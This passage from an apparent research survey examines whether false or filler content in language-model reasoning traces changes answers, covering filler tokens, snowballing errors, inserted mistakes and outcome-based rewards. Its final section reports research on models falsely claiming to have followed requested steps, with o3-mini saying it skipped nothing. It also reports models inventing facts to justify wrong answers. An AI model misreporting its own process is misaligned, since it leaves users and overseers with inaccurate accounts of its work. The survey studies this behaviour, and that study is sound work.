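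The researchers describe these results as largely consistent with their main ones, because the model solved only 1.3% of Wilson mazes before fine-tuning. But it did at least as well on those mazes when it learned from paths alone, so the swapped traces brought no gain. Swapped traces did considerable harm in caves, and only correct traces helped on depth-first mazes. The large benefit from irrelevant traces did not carry over to Qwen. The researchers suggest that Qwen may already have been trained on maze problems, which would explain why it needed so little help.

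### Rewarding correct paths

The researchers then trained the small models further with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct paths regardless of the traces. On random-wall mazes, accuracy for the model trained on correct traces rose from 56.2% to 89.1%. Over the same period, the share of its correct paths that followed a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

The newly solved mazes don't fully explain this, even if all of them had invalid traces. Multiplying the figures shows that the model also reached the right path after a valid trace less often, on 38.7% of all mazes after this training compared with 45.6% before it. Right paths after invalid traces rose from 10.6% of all mazes to 50.4%. Rewards don't always have this effect. The Wilson model improved from 79.9% to 89.6% on its own type of maze, while the share of its correct paths with valid traces stayed at 97–98%. The models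 trained on swapped traces also improved, to 98.5% on random-wall mazes and 99.5% on Wilson mazes, but still produced no valid traces.

### How dots can add computation

In each layer, a language model can combine what it has computed for one token with what it has computed for earlier tokens. If ten dots follow a question, the model can work on the question at ten more positions in parallel and use the results when it reaches the answer. The dots are the same whatever the model computes, so they can't carry a result back to the first layer as new input.

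A model with 60 layers can carry out a chain of about 60 dependent steps before it answers, however many filler dots it gets. When the model writes its own reasoning instead, each new token goes back to the first layer, so 100 tokens of reasoning can in principle make the chain about 100 times as long.

*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) uses a problem that suits parallel work. The model gets a list of short strings of digits and has to decide whether any three add up to a multiple of 10 in every position. For example, 10, 73 and 27 do, because 1 + 7 + 2 = 10 and 0 + 3 + 7 = 10. A list of 12 items has 220 possible trios but only 66 pairs. The model can add one pair at each dot, then look in the next layer for a third item that completes the sum.

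A model with 34 million parameters solved every 12-item problem when it used dots. Without them it solved 66%, which is close to guessing. The model had to learn to use the dots from training examples, half of which contained dots and half the written sums of pairs. When Pfau and colleagues trained a model only on examples with dots, the dots didn't help. Nor did they help in eight of nine runs where the written examples solved the problem through steps that depended on one another.

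*Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) proves that transformers with a fixed number of layers, given enough padding tokens such as dots, can solve exactly the problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that can be solved by circuits with a fixed number of layers, where the gates can count their inputs and the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) also proves that extra tokens add power, but by allowing more computation in parallel, not more sequential steps. A model can get more sequential steps without writing more text by running its layers repeatedly, as *Looped Transformers* (2026) explains.

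Most theorists believe that TC⁰ leaves out some fairly simple problems, such as deciding whether a route connects two points in a network. If they are right, a model can solve such problems with a long enough written trace but not with dots alone. Finding a way through a maze is one of these problems, but the theorems don't rule out success on 30 × 30 mazes because they concern inputs of unlimited size. The maze models also wrote their paths one move at a time, which gave them sequential steps even when the trace was useless.

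### Filler text in ordinary models

Language models from 2022 and 2023 did not seem to benefit from filler text without special training. Wei and colleagues' early test with dots brought almost no gain. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* describes a larger test, in which researchers replaced a 175-billion-parameter model's traces with ellipses on eight multiple-choice tasks. The ellipses did not raise accuracy on any task and lowered it slightly on some. Real traces had raised accuracy on one of the tasks, algebra word problems, from 28% to 43%.

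Filler text has helped some newer models. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) had models answer easy competition math problems without any reasoning. Claude Opus 4.5 got 45.2% right when it answered immediately and 51.0% when the numbers from 1 to 300 came between the question and the answer. Dots, mock Latin and repeating the problem worked about as well. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o gained nothing from filler, so earlier findings probably differed because the models were weaker.

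The prompt told Claude that the filler would give it extra space to process the problem, which might have encouraged it to answer more carefully. To check this, Greenblatt kept that statement in the prompt but removed the filler. Accuracy was 45.8%, barely above the original figure, so the statement had almost no effect and the gain came from the filler tokens.

Two studies from July 2026 extend these results. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, tested open models on arithmetic, recalled facts and systems of equations. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, gave counting sequences to 13 models. The table shows selected results from all three studies, including some in which filler did not help.

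| Model | Task | Accuracy without filler | Accuracy with filler | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | Systems of equations | 31.1% | 61.0% | Brauer and colleagues |
| Kimi K2 | Systems of equations | 18.4% | 36.4% | Brauer and colleagues |
| DeepSeek V3 | Adding two recalled facts | 21.1% | 24.1% | Brauer and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Four-digit multiplication | 71.8% | 81.8% | Baherwani and colleagues |
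| GPT-5.2 | Four-digit multiplication | 33.2% | 30.9% | Baherwani and colleagues |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Nested arithmetic | 53.2% | 31.8% | Greenblatt |

Brauer and colleagues also looked at what the models computed at the filler dots. When DeepSeek V3 had to add the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, for instance, the logit lens tended to show the first number at early dots, the second at later ones, and the sum just before the answer. When the model was wrong, it had usually recalled both numbers but not added them. They also copied the internal states at the dots from one question to another. In a simpler addition task with 100 dots, this made the model give the other question's answer 13% of the time, so the answer depended on what the model computed there.

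In one multiplication test, filler helped Qwen3-235B even when Baherwani and colleagues prevented the model from using the question at the filler positions, so not all of the benefit comes from work on the question. They suggest that the extra tokens may change how the model distributes its attention. However, filler lists of animals or colours lowered Qwen3.5-397B's multiplication accuracy from about 90% to almost zero, as the model abandoned the short answer format and wrote long responses.

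*Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) found that the best type and amount of filler varied among smaller open models. Small models tended to benefit from almost any extra tokens on general and scientific questions. Greenblatt, however, found that weaker models gained little in mathematics. The results may differ because the questions needed different kinds of work.

These gains are large enough to confound comparisons between a false statement and no statement. When Kimi K2.5 wrote 25 dots, about as many tokens as a sentence, its accuracy on systems of equations rose from 28.7% to 39.2%. A false sentence in the same place might raise accuracy by a similar amount through its length alone. One more sentence should matter much less in a trace that already has thousands of tokens.

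Filler also helps much less than a full reasoning trace. With up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 90.6% of Greenblatt's competition problems. Filler produced about an eighth of the improvement that this reasoning did.

### Worked examples with wrong steps

Some earlier experiments put the false statements in the prompt. In *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2022), Boshi Wang and colleagues gave models worked examples with invalid reasoning. The models kept 80–90% of the performance they had with valid examples, and still wrote coherent reasoning of their own. Performance depended much more on whether the reasoning in the examples was relevant to their questions and had its steps in the right order. In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues found that logically invalid examples improved results on BIG-Bench Hard about as much as valid ones.

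The experiments suggest that much of the benefit of worked examples comes from their format, at least when the model already knows how to do the steps. A wrong step in an example is about a different question, so the model can copy the layout and do its own calculations. The experiments don't show that a model can safely use a wrong number in its own trace, where the error concerns the question it has to answer.

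The benefit of format is also limited. In 2024, Kaya Stechly and colleagues found that worked examples helped with block-stacking puzzles mainly when they closely matched the problem, and that the benefit faded as the stacks grew taller than those in the examples.

Researchers have found a similar tolerance for errors in training traces. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Dacheng Li and colleagues, who trained smaller models on mathematical traces full of incorrect operations. The models still improved considerably over their original versions. But that improvement reflects everything the models learned from the traces, such as when to divide a problem into parts, so it doesn't show that the incorrect operations helped.

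### Whether traces have dependable meaning

Kambhampati and colleagues argue against reading traces as records of reasoning. They accept that traces improve accuracy and that readers may sometimes be able to follow them, but they think this readability may be a by-product of training on human writing. They propose treating a trace as an addition to the prompt that can make a correct answer more likely even if it is false or unreadable. Kambhampati's working hypothesis, as he told Quanta Magazine, is that models perform "approximate retrieval" from their training data, and that the trace makes useful material easier to retrieve.

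His group has some evidence from ordinary language models as well as from mazes. When they fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models to answer questions, incorrect traces produced better results than correct ones. In a related study, the long traces of DeepSeek's R1 were the most useful for training other models, but people rated them the hardest to interpret. Kambhampati and colleagues make an exception for requests to tools, which the receiving software must be able to process. The exception doesn't cover invented program output, even if it looks like a tool's reply, because no tool was involved.

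The maze models are weak evidence about large language models because they are small and learned a single fixed format. The researchers had good reason to choose them, since nobody can check R1's rambling traces as exactly. But Qwen3-8B did not benefit from swapped traces in the one test closer to ordinary use.

The maze experiment also differs from a case where a model encounters a false statement while answering. The swapped-trace model could learn from 500,000 examples that its traces were irrelevant. Ordinary models learn from text in which earlier sentences are usually relevant to later ones, and misleading traces changed most of their answers about anachronisms in Cox and colleagues' experiment. An experimenter could give a swapped trace to the maze model that learned from correct ones. If its accuracy fell sharply, that would show that this model relies on the content of the trace,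 even though another model learned to do without it.

Defenders of traces can cite the OpenAI model that solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics, in May 2026. Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that anyone could read the model's chain of thought, but OpenAI had published a summary that two human experts rewrote with the help of another model. Readers can follow the summary but can't check how well it matches the original trace.

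The open model DeepSeek V3 provides better evidence of a link between written steps and computation, at least for solving equations. Brauer and colleagues found that when the model solved equations in writing, each intermediate value appeared in its activations just before the model wrote it down. When it wrote dots instead, the values appeared in the order in which the model forms them when it answers immediately.

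Theory also limits how irrelevant the intermediate text can be. If a problem needs more dependent steps than the model has layers, the tokens have to carry results forward, and neither dots nor a randomly chosen trace can do that. But the tokens don't have to be readable to people. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) describes models that learn to reason with abstract tokens. A trace in English could likewise carry information other than its plain meaning, so a sentence that is false to a reader might still be useful to the model. Chem-R's drafts of molecules carried partial results in plain chemical notation, while most of the false claims around them seem to have carried nothing the model needed.

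## False steps that lead to wrong answers

A false step about the question can lead a model to a wrong answer, unlike filler text, which is neither right nor wrong. In the earlier example, the mean of 11, 14, 18, 20 and 22 was 17. Suppose the model writes that the numbers add up to 90 instead of 85. It then writes "90 / 5 =", and in the text it learned from, the next number is almost always 18. So it writes 18, which is correct for the division but is not the mean. To reach 17, it would have to ignore or contradict its own sum. If it adds that 18 is also the middle value, which is true, the text supports the wrong answer even more.

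### How one false statement leads to another

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) gave this process its usual name, snowballing, in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. They asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 1,500 yes-or-no questions about whether a number was prime, whether any US senator had both represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and whether a series of flights connected two cities. Each model answered "yes" or "no" before giving any reasoning more than 95% of the time. ChatGPT was right 39.9% of the time and GPT-4 16.6%. Whenever they were wrong, they went on to justify the wrong answer.

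GPT-4 answered that 9677 was not prime because it equalled 13 × 745. That product is 9685, and in a new conversation GPT-4 correctly said that 13 was not a factor of 9677. When Zhang and colleagues asked each model separately about its own false claims, ChatGPT rejected 67% of them and GPT-4 rejected 87%. The researchers suggest that the models made these claims to stay consistent with the first word of their answers, not because they lacked the knowledge.

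The 67% and 87% figures may overstate the models' knowledge. The correct answer to nearly all the follow-up questions was "no", so a model that tended to answer "no" would have done well. The design also explains some of the low accuracy, because the right answer was always "yes" for the primes and always "no" for the senators and flights.

In this experiment, the models made the false claims after giving the wrong answer, so the claims couldn't have caused it. Adding "Let's think step by step" made the models reason before answering, and cut the error rate to zero on the senator questions, at most 10% on the prime number questions and at most 30% on the flight questions. Some of the remaining errors began in the reasoning. In one, ChatGPT wrote that three flights left city E, when there were only two. It then listed a third flight that didn't exist, and chose it as the only one that could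 lead to the destination.

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) reports a similar pattern in long factual answers by newer models. In the Qwen3 family, a claim was more likely to be unsupported after an unsupported claim than after a supported one, by a factor of 1.08 in the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) and 1.71 in the 8-billion model. Larger models made fewer unsupported claims overall, which leaves more room for a high ratio, but the gap also grew in absolute terms. After a supported claim, the rate of unsupported claims was 74% in the smallest model and 29% in the 8-billion model. The ratios imply rates of about 80% and 50% after an unsupported claim, so the gap grew from about 6 percentage points to 21.

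Unsupported claims could also cluster because some topics are harder than others. Chakrabarti found the same pattern in answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, since neighbouring claims may concern the same obscure detail. Chakrabarti got better evidence by intervening between an unsupported claim and the next claim, making the model less likely to choose tokens on which it disagreed unusually strongly with a stronger model. This prevented 21–60% of the unsupported claims that would have followed. Some of the benefit could have come from the stronger model's knowledge, although the method held the average disagreement between the two models constant.

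### Values that later steps use

A wrong number does the most damage when the model has no other source for the correct value. *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (Kudo, Aoki et al., 2024) looked for this kind of dependence in problems like "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?". The models wrote that B = 5, then that A = 1 + 5, then that A = 6. In Qwen2.5-7B, the best probe could read the value of A from the hidden states only 17.9% of the time before the model began writing its steps, but 97.4% of the time while it wrote them, so the model seems to have worked out the answer as it wrote.

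The researchers then replaced hidden states with those from another problem. Replacing them in the trace often switched the answer to the other problem's, while replacing them in the question had little effect. Each result depended mainly on the trace's most recent statement of the value used to compute it. If that value was wrong, the model would probably use it anyway, even though the question still contained the right equation.

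Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to write out long multiplication, then changed one number in its working. To multiply 8493 by 7, the model starts with 3 × 7 = 21, writes 1 and carries 2. Next, 9 × 7 plus the carry makes 65, so it writes 5 and carries 6. When the researchers changed the first carry from 2 to 4, the model got 67 for the second sum and made no errors of its own, so its product changed from 59451 to 59471.

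Some changed values had no effect on the product. When the model multiplied 7967 by 1, changing a carry from 0 to 9 altered the next digit in the working, but the model still wrote the right product, apparently by copying 7967. Shortcuts like this, usually in multiplication by 0 or 1, were the most common reason that a changed value didn't change the product. Zhu and colleagues also removed the words from the training traces, leaving only numbers and symbols, and the model did about as well. In this task, then, a false value was much more harmful than a false remark about it. Similarly, wrong drafts did more harm than wrong functional-group names in Chem-R's traces.

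These models learned a fixed format from examples or training, which may have made them unusually dependent on it. Jia and Mu used more varied problems. Their corrupted steps rarely misled the model on GSM8K, but on a harder set of multistep arithmetic problems, changing a number in one step led to a wrong answer in 64.5% of continuations. Misleading statements in words did so in only 18.6%. But in tasks about logical expressions and counting objects, changed numbers did slightly less harm than misleading words, probably because the model didn't need the numbers.

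The size of the error hardly mattered. Adding 1 to a number did about as much damage as more than doubling it. If the model had been checking whether its intermediate values were plausible, it should have caught larger errors more easily.

### Errors inserted into reasoning traces

Reasoning models usually recover from an inserted error on problems they can solve. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested nine open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on 600 mathematics, 231 science and 326 logic problems that every model had answered correctly. They interrupted each reasoning trace at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through, made one of seven changes, and had the model continue from there eight times.

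In most cases, the models still reached the right answer in at least five of the eight continuations. Larger models recovered more often, and early changes did more damage than late ones. Accuracy was similar after most kinds of change, including wrong steps and invented mathematical facts. Paraphrasing, which was meant to be harmless, lowered accuracy most consistently.

Recovery often took extra text. The table shows how much longer the traces became, not counting the inserted text.

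| Change to the trace | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | QwQ-32B | Phi-4-reasoning-plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct next step from another model | +14% | +1% | +8% | +404% |
| Paraphrase of the trace so far | −37% | −62% | −44% | +331% |
| Random characters | +111% | +6% | +6% | +502% |
| Unrelated Wikipedia paragraph | +665% | +54% | +167% | +625% |
| Wrong next step | +32% | +10% | +16% | +390% |
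| Invented mathematical fact | +66% | +15% | +18% | +392% |
| Start of an unrelated line of reasoning | +146% | +22% | +35% | +441% |

The first row, where the inserted statement is correct, is the best baseline for judging how much text a false statement adds, because it also interrupts the model with someone else's words. A wrong step or an invented fact increased the length of QwQ-32B's output by only about 8 to 10 percentage points more than a correct statement did. Phi-4-reasoning-plus wrote no more after a false statement than after a correct one, so nearly all its extra text must have had another cause. All four models wrote more after an irrelevant paragraph than after false mathematics.

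The models differed more when errors were repeated. On the logic problems, the researchers inserted up to five wrong steps, with a paragraph of the model's own reasoning between them. QwQ-32B's accuracy was 99.8% after one wrong step and 99.1% after five. For the 7-billion-parameter R1 model, it fell from 94.2% to 84.9%, and for the 1.5-billion model, from 63.4% to 45.6%. The inserted step may not fully explain the smallest model's low accuracy after one wrong step, since a model that has solved a problem once can fail on another attempt.

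The models' own expressions of doubt may help explain both the recoveries and the damage from paraphrasing. In one problem, putting a 5 in front of a two-digit number gives a number 12 less than nine times the original. The researchers inserted a made-up rule that the difference is always 10. The model wrote "Wait, no", returned to the wording of the question and set up the right equation. About 15% of sentences in undisturbed traces expressed doubt, compared with about 8% after a paraphrase, which removed many such phrases from the earlier text. However, the paraphrase rewrote the whole trace up to that point, while the other changes affected only the latest step, so the amount of rewriting could explain some of the damage.

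The inserted steps may also have been easier to recover from than they seem. A language model wrote the "wrong" steps, and the example that von Recum and colleagues give from this problem is correct. It states that the new number is 500 plus the original, and that this is 12 less than nine times the original. If many other steps were also correct by accident, the figures overstate how well the models handle real errors.

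### Recovery without a written correction

A model can give the right final answer even when its trace contains an error that it never corrects. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, started traces with an arithmetic mistake such as 3 + 4 = 6. In one case, the mistake led a 32-billion-parameter R1 model to conclude in its trace that the answer was $20, but it then gave the correct final answer, $18. Three R1 models reached a wrong conclusion in the trace and then gave the right answer on between 55% and 78% of GSM8K questions. They explicitly corrected the error on fewer than 6%. Qwen3-4B corrected the error within its trace more often, on 42.7% of GSM8K questions and 81.9% of MATH-500 questions.

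The traces must have contained enough correct information for the R1 models to recover the answer, because the pattern persisted when the researchers hid the question. Without the question, the models could not have ignored the trace and solved the problem again.

Models recovered much less often from their own errors than from inserted ones, reaching the right answer after up to 11% of their own wrong traces. Phan and colleagues report that such recoveries made up at most 1.9% of all ordinary responses, most of which had correct traces.

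Inserted errors and a model's own errors probably occur on different questions. An inserted error such as 3 + 4 = 6 is usually in a step the model can do correctly, whereas an error the model makes itself often means it can't solve the problem. Tests with inserted errors may therefore make models look better at recovering than they are in normal use. But the low recovery rate from models' own errors doesn't show how much harm those errors caused, since the model might have failed without them.

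### When the first step is wrong

The same difficulty affects the main result of Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*. They sampled 64 traces for each of 60 AIME competition problems and treated everything before the first "Alternatively" as the first step. They ended the model's reasoning there, asked for an answer, and counted the step as incorrect if the answer was wrong. For a 7-billion-parameter R1 model, final accuracy was on average 40% lower after an incorrect first step.

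Under this definition, an "incorrect" step may just be incomplete rather than false, for instance because the model has set up the problem but not yet solved it. Harder questions also tend to produce both bad first steps and wrong final answers, even if the bad steps don't cause the wrong answers.

Suppose a hypothetical model gets the first step right 80% of the time on an easy question and 20% of the time on a hard one. It answers the easy question correctly 90% of the time and the hard one 30% of the time, whether or not the first step was right. If we pool equal numbers of traces from both questions, accuracy is 78% after a correct first step and 42% after an incorrect one, a gap of 36 percentage points even though the first step has no effect on the answer.

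Liao and colleagues partly controlled for question difficulty by leaving out questions the model always or never solved and dividing the rest into three groups by difficulty. Accuracy was still 43% lower after an incorrect first step in the hardest group and 33% lower in the easiest. But the questions within a group still differ, so comparing traces for the same question would have been better.

Their interventions give more direct evidence of harm. They took a correct written solution, removed the sentences stating the final answer, and used the rest as the first step of a new trace. In a second version, they changed the result by 1 or 10, so a solution might end with 100 + 13 = 103. The model then continued from the word "Alternatively".

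| Model | Accuracy after the correct version | Accuracy after the altered version |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 94.8% | 28.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.4% | 37.0% |

Here, the question and nearly all of the text were the same, so the wrong result must have caused the drop. The model could often have corrected it by rechecking a single addition. But a nearly complete solution with a wrong result is not a typical first step. The correct version also nearly gives the model the answer, so it sets a high baseline.

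In a further test, they compared a wrong first step with no first step. They collected flawed openings written by the 7-billion-parameter R1 model and kept only those from which two models had failed to reach the right answer. In one geometry problem, the opening subtracted a length that it should have added. Most of the eight models did 3.7 to 11.4 percentage points worse with these openings than with the question alone, which is about two to six more wrong answers on only 53 questions. The largest model, Qwen3-235B, did no worse. The flawed openings therefore did much less harm than the 40% figure might suggest.

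### Invented support for a planted error

A model may also invent facts that support an error it has read. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, gave models 200 factual questions along with documents that contained wrong answers. One document placed The Hague in Douglas County. Llama 4 Maverick accepted this and wrote that it had found a village called The Hague in Nebraska, but no such village exists. When another document described "Load" as a platform game, the model wrote that such a game existed.

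An automatic search found claims of independent knowledge in 15.2% of the answers in which Llama 4 Maverick followed the document, and in 3.6–6.2% of such answers from the other seven model versions. About 40% of the flagged cases were false alarms, so Llama's true rate may be nearer 9%. But roughly two thirds of all answers that followed the document came from a condition that told the model to use only the document. Answers needed little other support under that instruction, so invented support may be more common when models can also draw on other knowledge.

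The invented support came before the final answer, so it could have contributed to the error, but the study did not test this. Another result gives some reason to doubt that it did. When a model gave opposite answers to the same question under different instructions, its two pieces of reasoning were almost as similar as when its answers agreed, and in both cases they mostly repeated the same facts. The village in Nebraska may therefore have been a result of the model accepting the document, like the false premises that models wrote when researchers steered them towards a wrong answer.

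### What makes a false step harmful

On a question the model would otherwise answer correctly, the danger depends on whether the model uses the false statement and whether it catches the error. Let u be the chance that the answer depends on the false statement if the model doesn't correct it. Let n be the chance that the model notices the error, and f the chance that it then fixes it. If these are independent,

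chance of a wrong answer = u(1 − nf)

Suppose an uncorrected false step has a 90% chance of making the answer wrong (u = 0.9), and the model notices half of its false steps (n = 0.5) and repairs 40% of those it notices (f = 0.4). The model gets the answer wrong 72% of the time. If it noticed every error, it would still be wrong 54% of the time, because it would fail to repair most of them. If the answer hardly depends on the false step (u = 0.05), the risk falls to 4%.

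The chance that a false step leads to a wrong answer depends on the question, because a model can redo a calculation but can't work out an obscure fact it doesn't remember. Jia and Mu's results fit this explanation. On MMLU, false steps led to wrong answers in 7.5% of continuations on high-school psychology and 53.7% on global facts. The model was also less accurate on the subjects where this happened more often, so a lack of knowledge may matter more than the form of the question.

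The comparison across benchmarks is less secure. Two human annotators checked a sample of the BIG-Bench Hard answers that Jia and Mu had counted as wrong, and judged 40% of them correct. In a separate random sample, the annotators found that errors had led to wrong answers in 24% of cases on BIG-Bench Hard, 15% on MMLU and none on GSM8K. The order of difficulty remained the same, but the differences between benchmarks were smaller.

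The position of an error matters partly because it determines how many later steps can depend on it. In the same study, false steps led to wrong answers in 33.5% of cases when they came a quarter of the way through the trace, and in 22.5% when they came three quarters of the way through. The rate was 41.0% when at least nine steps remained and 19.7% when one or two remained. A longer remaining trace also gives the model more chances to catch the mistake, but these models evidently didn't catch it often enough to offset the extra dependence.

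Training to reason seems to make models better at catching errors. On MMLU, false steps led to wrong answers in 62.8% of Llama-3.1-8B's continuations, but in only 2.7% of a 7-billion-parameter R1 model's. However, the researchers altered the R1 model's written solution, which comes after its main reasoning, so the right answer may already have been in its input. That would have made recovery much easier.

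*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) attributes failed self-correction mainly to models not noticing their errors as they write. This conclusion is based on 27,568 altered continuations by four open models not specialised for reasoning. But even when told where the error was, the models solved fewer than 40% of the problems, so noticing an error would often not have been enough for them to fix it.

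## Rewards for correct answers and the removal of false claims

Models might make fewer false claims if training penalised them. But reasoning models usually learn from an outcome-only reward, which depends on the final answer and ignores the trace. If A is the model's answer and y is the reference answer, the expected reward is

J = E[r(A, y)]

Here r is the reward for one answer, such as 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and E is an average over questions and the model's responses. The formula doesn't include the trace, so, as Li and colleagues point out, two models that give the same answers with the same probabilities have the same J, whatever they write first. If one model invents a program output in every trace, another never does, and both answer 60% of questions correctly, J is 0.6 for both.

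### An example with two kinds of trace

Training can still make a false claim more or less common if the claim changes the chance of a correct answer. In an earlier hypothetical example, a model wrote a made-up program output in 30% of its attempts at a question and was right in 80% of those. In the other 70%, it worked in prose and was right half the time. Its average reward was 0.59.

GRPO, a widely used training method, compares each response's reward with the average for a group of responses to the same question and makes those that score above the average more likely. The table shows what happens if the made-up output helps, does nothing or misleads.

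| Accuracy after a made-up output | Average reward | Made-up output, relative to average | Prose, relative to average | Made-up outputs become |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.59 | +0.21 | −0.09 | more common |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | neither |
| 30% | 0.44 | −0.14 | +0.06 | less common |

A simpler method is to retrain the model to imitate its own correct responses. In the first row, one round of retraining would raise the share of responses with a made-up output from 30% to 41%, which is their share of the correct responses. If the accuracy of each kind of response stayed the same, a second round would raise it to 52%. In the second row, the share would stay at 30%.

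Training leaves an inert claim as common as before only if the claim occurs independently of anything useful. GRPO gives every token in a response the same credit, so a false claim that often accompanies a useful step will become more common along with it. Training can also strengthen habits that have no effect on the reward, as it did when code use increased under random rewards.

*ContextRL* (2026) reports an example from a model that answers questions about images. The picture showed two pairs of magnets. The model wrote that the magnets in the first pair attracted each other, although their south poles faced each other, and then chose the correct option. A reward based only on the final answer would have reinforced the whole response, including the mistake.

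### Whether correct reasoning becomes more common

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, are more optimistic about outcome-only rewards. Let α be the chance of a correct answer after a correct trace, β the chance after an incorrect one, and p the share of traces that are correct. With large groups, the average credit that GRPO gives an incorrect trace is

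−p(α − β) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If α is greater than β, this is negative, and incorrect traces become less common. Wen and colleagues assume that α is greater, and acknowledge that training may reinforce incorrect reasoning where it isn't. The theorem therefore covers false claims that lower accuracy, and gives no reason to expect training to remove inert or helpful ones.

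They also trained Qwen2.5-32B on mathematics problems and had another model judge its traces. Among responses with correct answers, the share with correct reasoning rose steadily but slowly. After 180 training steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial fraction of those responses still contained flawed reasoning. On these questions, β must have been close to 1, because flawed traces almost always led to correct answers too. Since α and β were nearly equal, training put almost no pressure on the model to remove the flaws.

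In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found less improvement. They used Qwen3-32B to judge correct responses by three models, and 20–40% were judged to have flawed reasoning. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an outcome-only reward, its accuracy rose but the share of flawed responses stayed at about 30%. The two studies used different models and judges, which may explain the difference. Both counted incomplete reasoning as flawed, so these figures are not rates of false statements.

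Outcome-only training can also reduce the trace's effect on the final answer. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 reasoning tasks. They cut each trace short at many points and compared the probability of the model's final answer at each point with its probability after the full trace. The difference, which measures the trace's importance, fell during training on 19 tasks. It ended below 0.1 on 18, which suggests that the model's answer was mostly determined before the trace began.

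They also trained the model to answer without a trace. On tasks where its traces had ended up both unimportant and too vague for another model to infer the answer from, this worked about as well as training it to reason, averaging 5 percentage points better. On the other tasks, training it to reason was 18 points better. If the whole trace does not affect the answer, neither do the false claims in it, and a reward based only on the outcome does not favor removing them.

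### Rewards for making the reference answer more likely

Some newer methods reward a reasoning trace for making the reference answer more likely, so no program has to judge the model's own answer. In *GeneralThinker* (2026), for example, the reward is the log-probability of the reference answer given the model's own reasoning, measured with teacher forcing.

*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) compares several such methods, including VeriFree, which comes from *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025). *Native Reasoning Models* (2026) introduces another, and the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes NOVER and P2S.

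| Method | What the reward measures |
|---|---|
| VeriFree | The probability of the whole reference answer after the trace |
| RLPR | The average probability of each token in the reference answer |
| Log-probability reward | The log-probability of the reference answer |
| JEPO | The logarithm of the answer's average probability over several traces |
| NOVER | How well the trace predicts the reference answer, ranked against other traces for the same question |
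| Native Reasoning Training | How much the trace raises the model's confidence in the reference answer |
| P2S | How much each part of the trace helps predict a later part of a model solution |

None of these rewards checks whether a step is true. P2S comes closest, because it compares the trace with a worked solution. But a model writes that solution after seeing the answer, and the method selects it for making the reference answer likely. On average, VeriFree's reward equals the reward for matching the reference answer exactly, so the argument about J applies to it directly.

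The invented figures in the Ballarat example show how a log-probability reward might affect training. The reward would be −0.511 for the true statement, −0.598 for the false claim that Ballarat is a suburb of Melbourne, and −0.916 for no statement. If these occur 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, the average reward is −0.618. The false claim's reward is slightly above this average, so training would at first make both statements more common. As the model omitted a statement less often, the average would rise above −0.598, and the true statement would start to replace the false one. A model that didn't know the true statement would learn to write the false one more often.

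These rewards can also remove false claims by removing the trace. When Kwiatkowski and colleagues trained two 3-billion-parameter models on mathematical proofs with a log-probability reward, the average trace fell from 474 tokens to 9 for Llama and from 226 to 5 for Qwen, including formatting. The models then predicted the reference proofs about as well as models trained to write proofs directly. Before training, shorter traces had tended to make the reference answer more likely, which may be why the traces began to shrink. On problems with short answers, the traces shrank at first but recovered, and the models were about as accurate as models rewarded for correct answers.

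### When the grader can't see the process

In an undated post, Halstead and Westover argue that some training may reward models for false reports about how they reached their answers. Their argument is about deliberative alignment, a method OpenAI used for its o-series reasoning models. The models first learn from examples of reasoning about OpenAI's written rules. Later, during reinforcement learning, a reward model scores their replies without access to the reasoning behind them.

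Suppose a user asks for a particular method, and the model gets an answer in another way. It can start again, admit that it didn't follow the instructions, or claim that it did. The reward model can't distinguish a true claim from a false one, so, other things being equal, it should score the claim above the admission. An admission may still score better if the answer looks doubtful, because the reward model may penalize an error less if it comes with a warning. Halstead and Westover therefore expect false reports to increase the reward mainly when the model believes that the requested method would have given the same answer.

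They asked o3-mini to carry out, without skipping any steps, a program that finds the prime factors of 6,340,427 by trying one divisor after another. The number is 1861 × 3407, but o3-mini almost always called it prime and often told the user that it had skipped nothing. When they removed a program comment implying that the number was prime, the model gave the same wrong answer but falsely claimed to have skipped nothing much less often. This fits the argument, since the comment would have made the model more confident in its answer.

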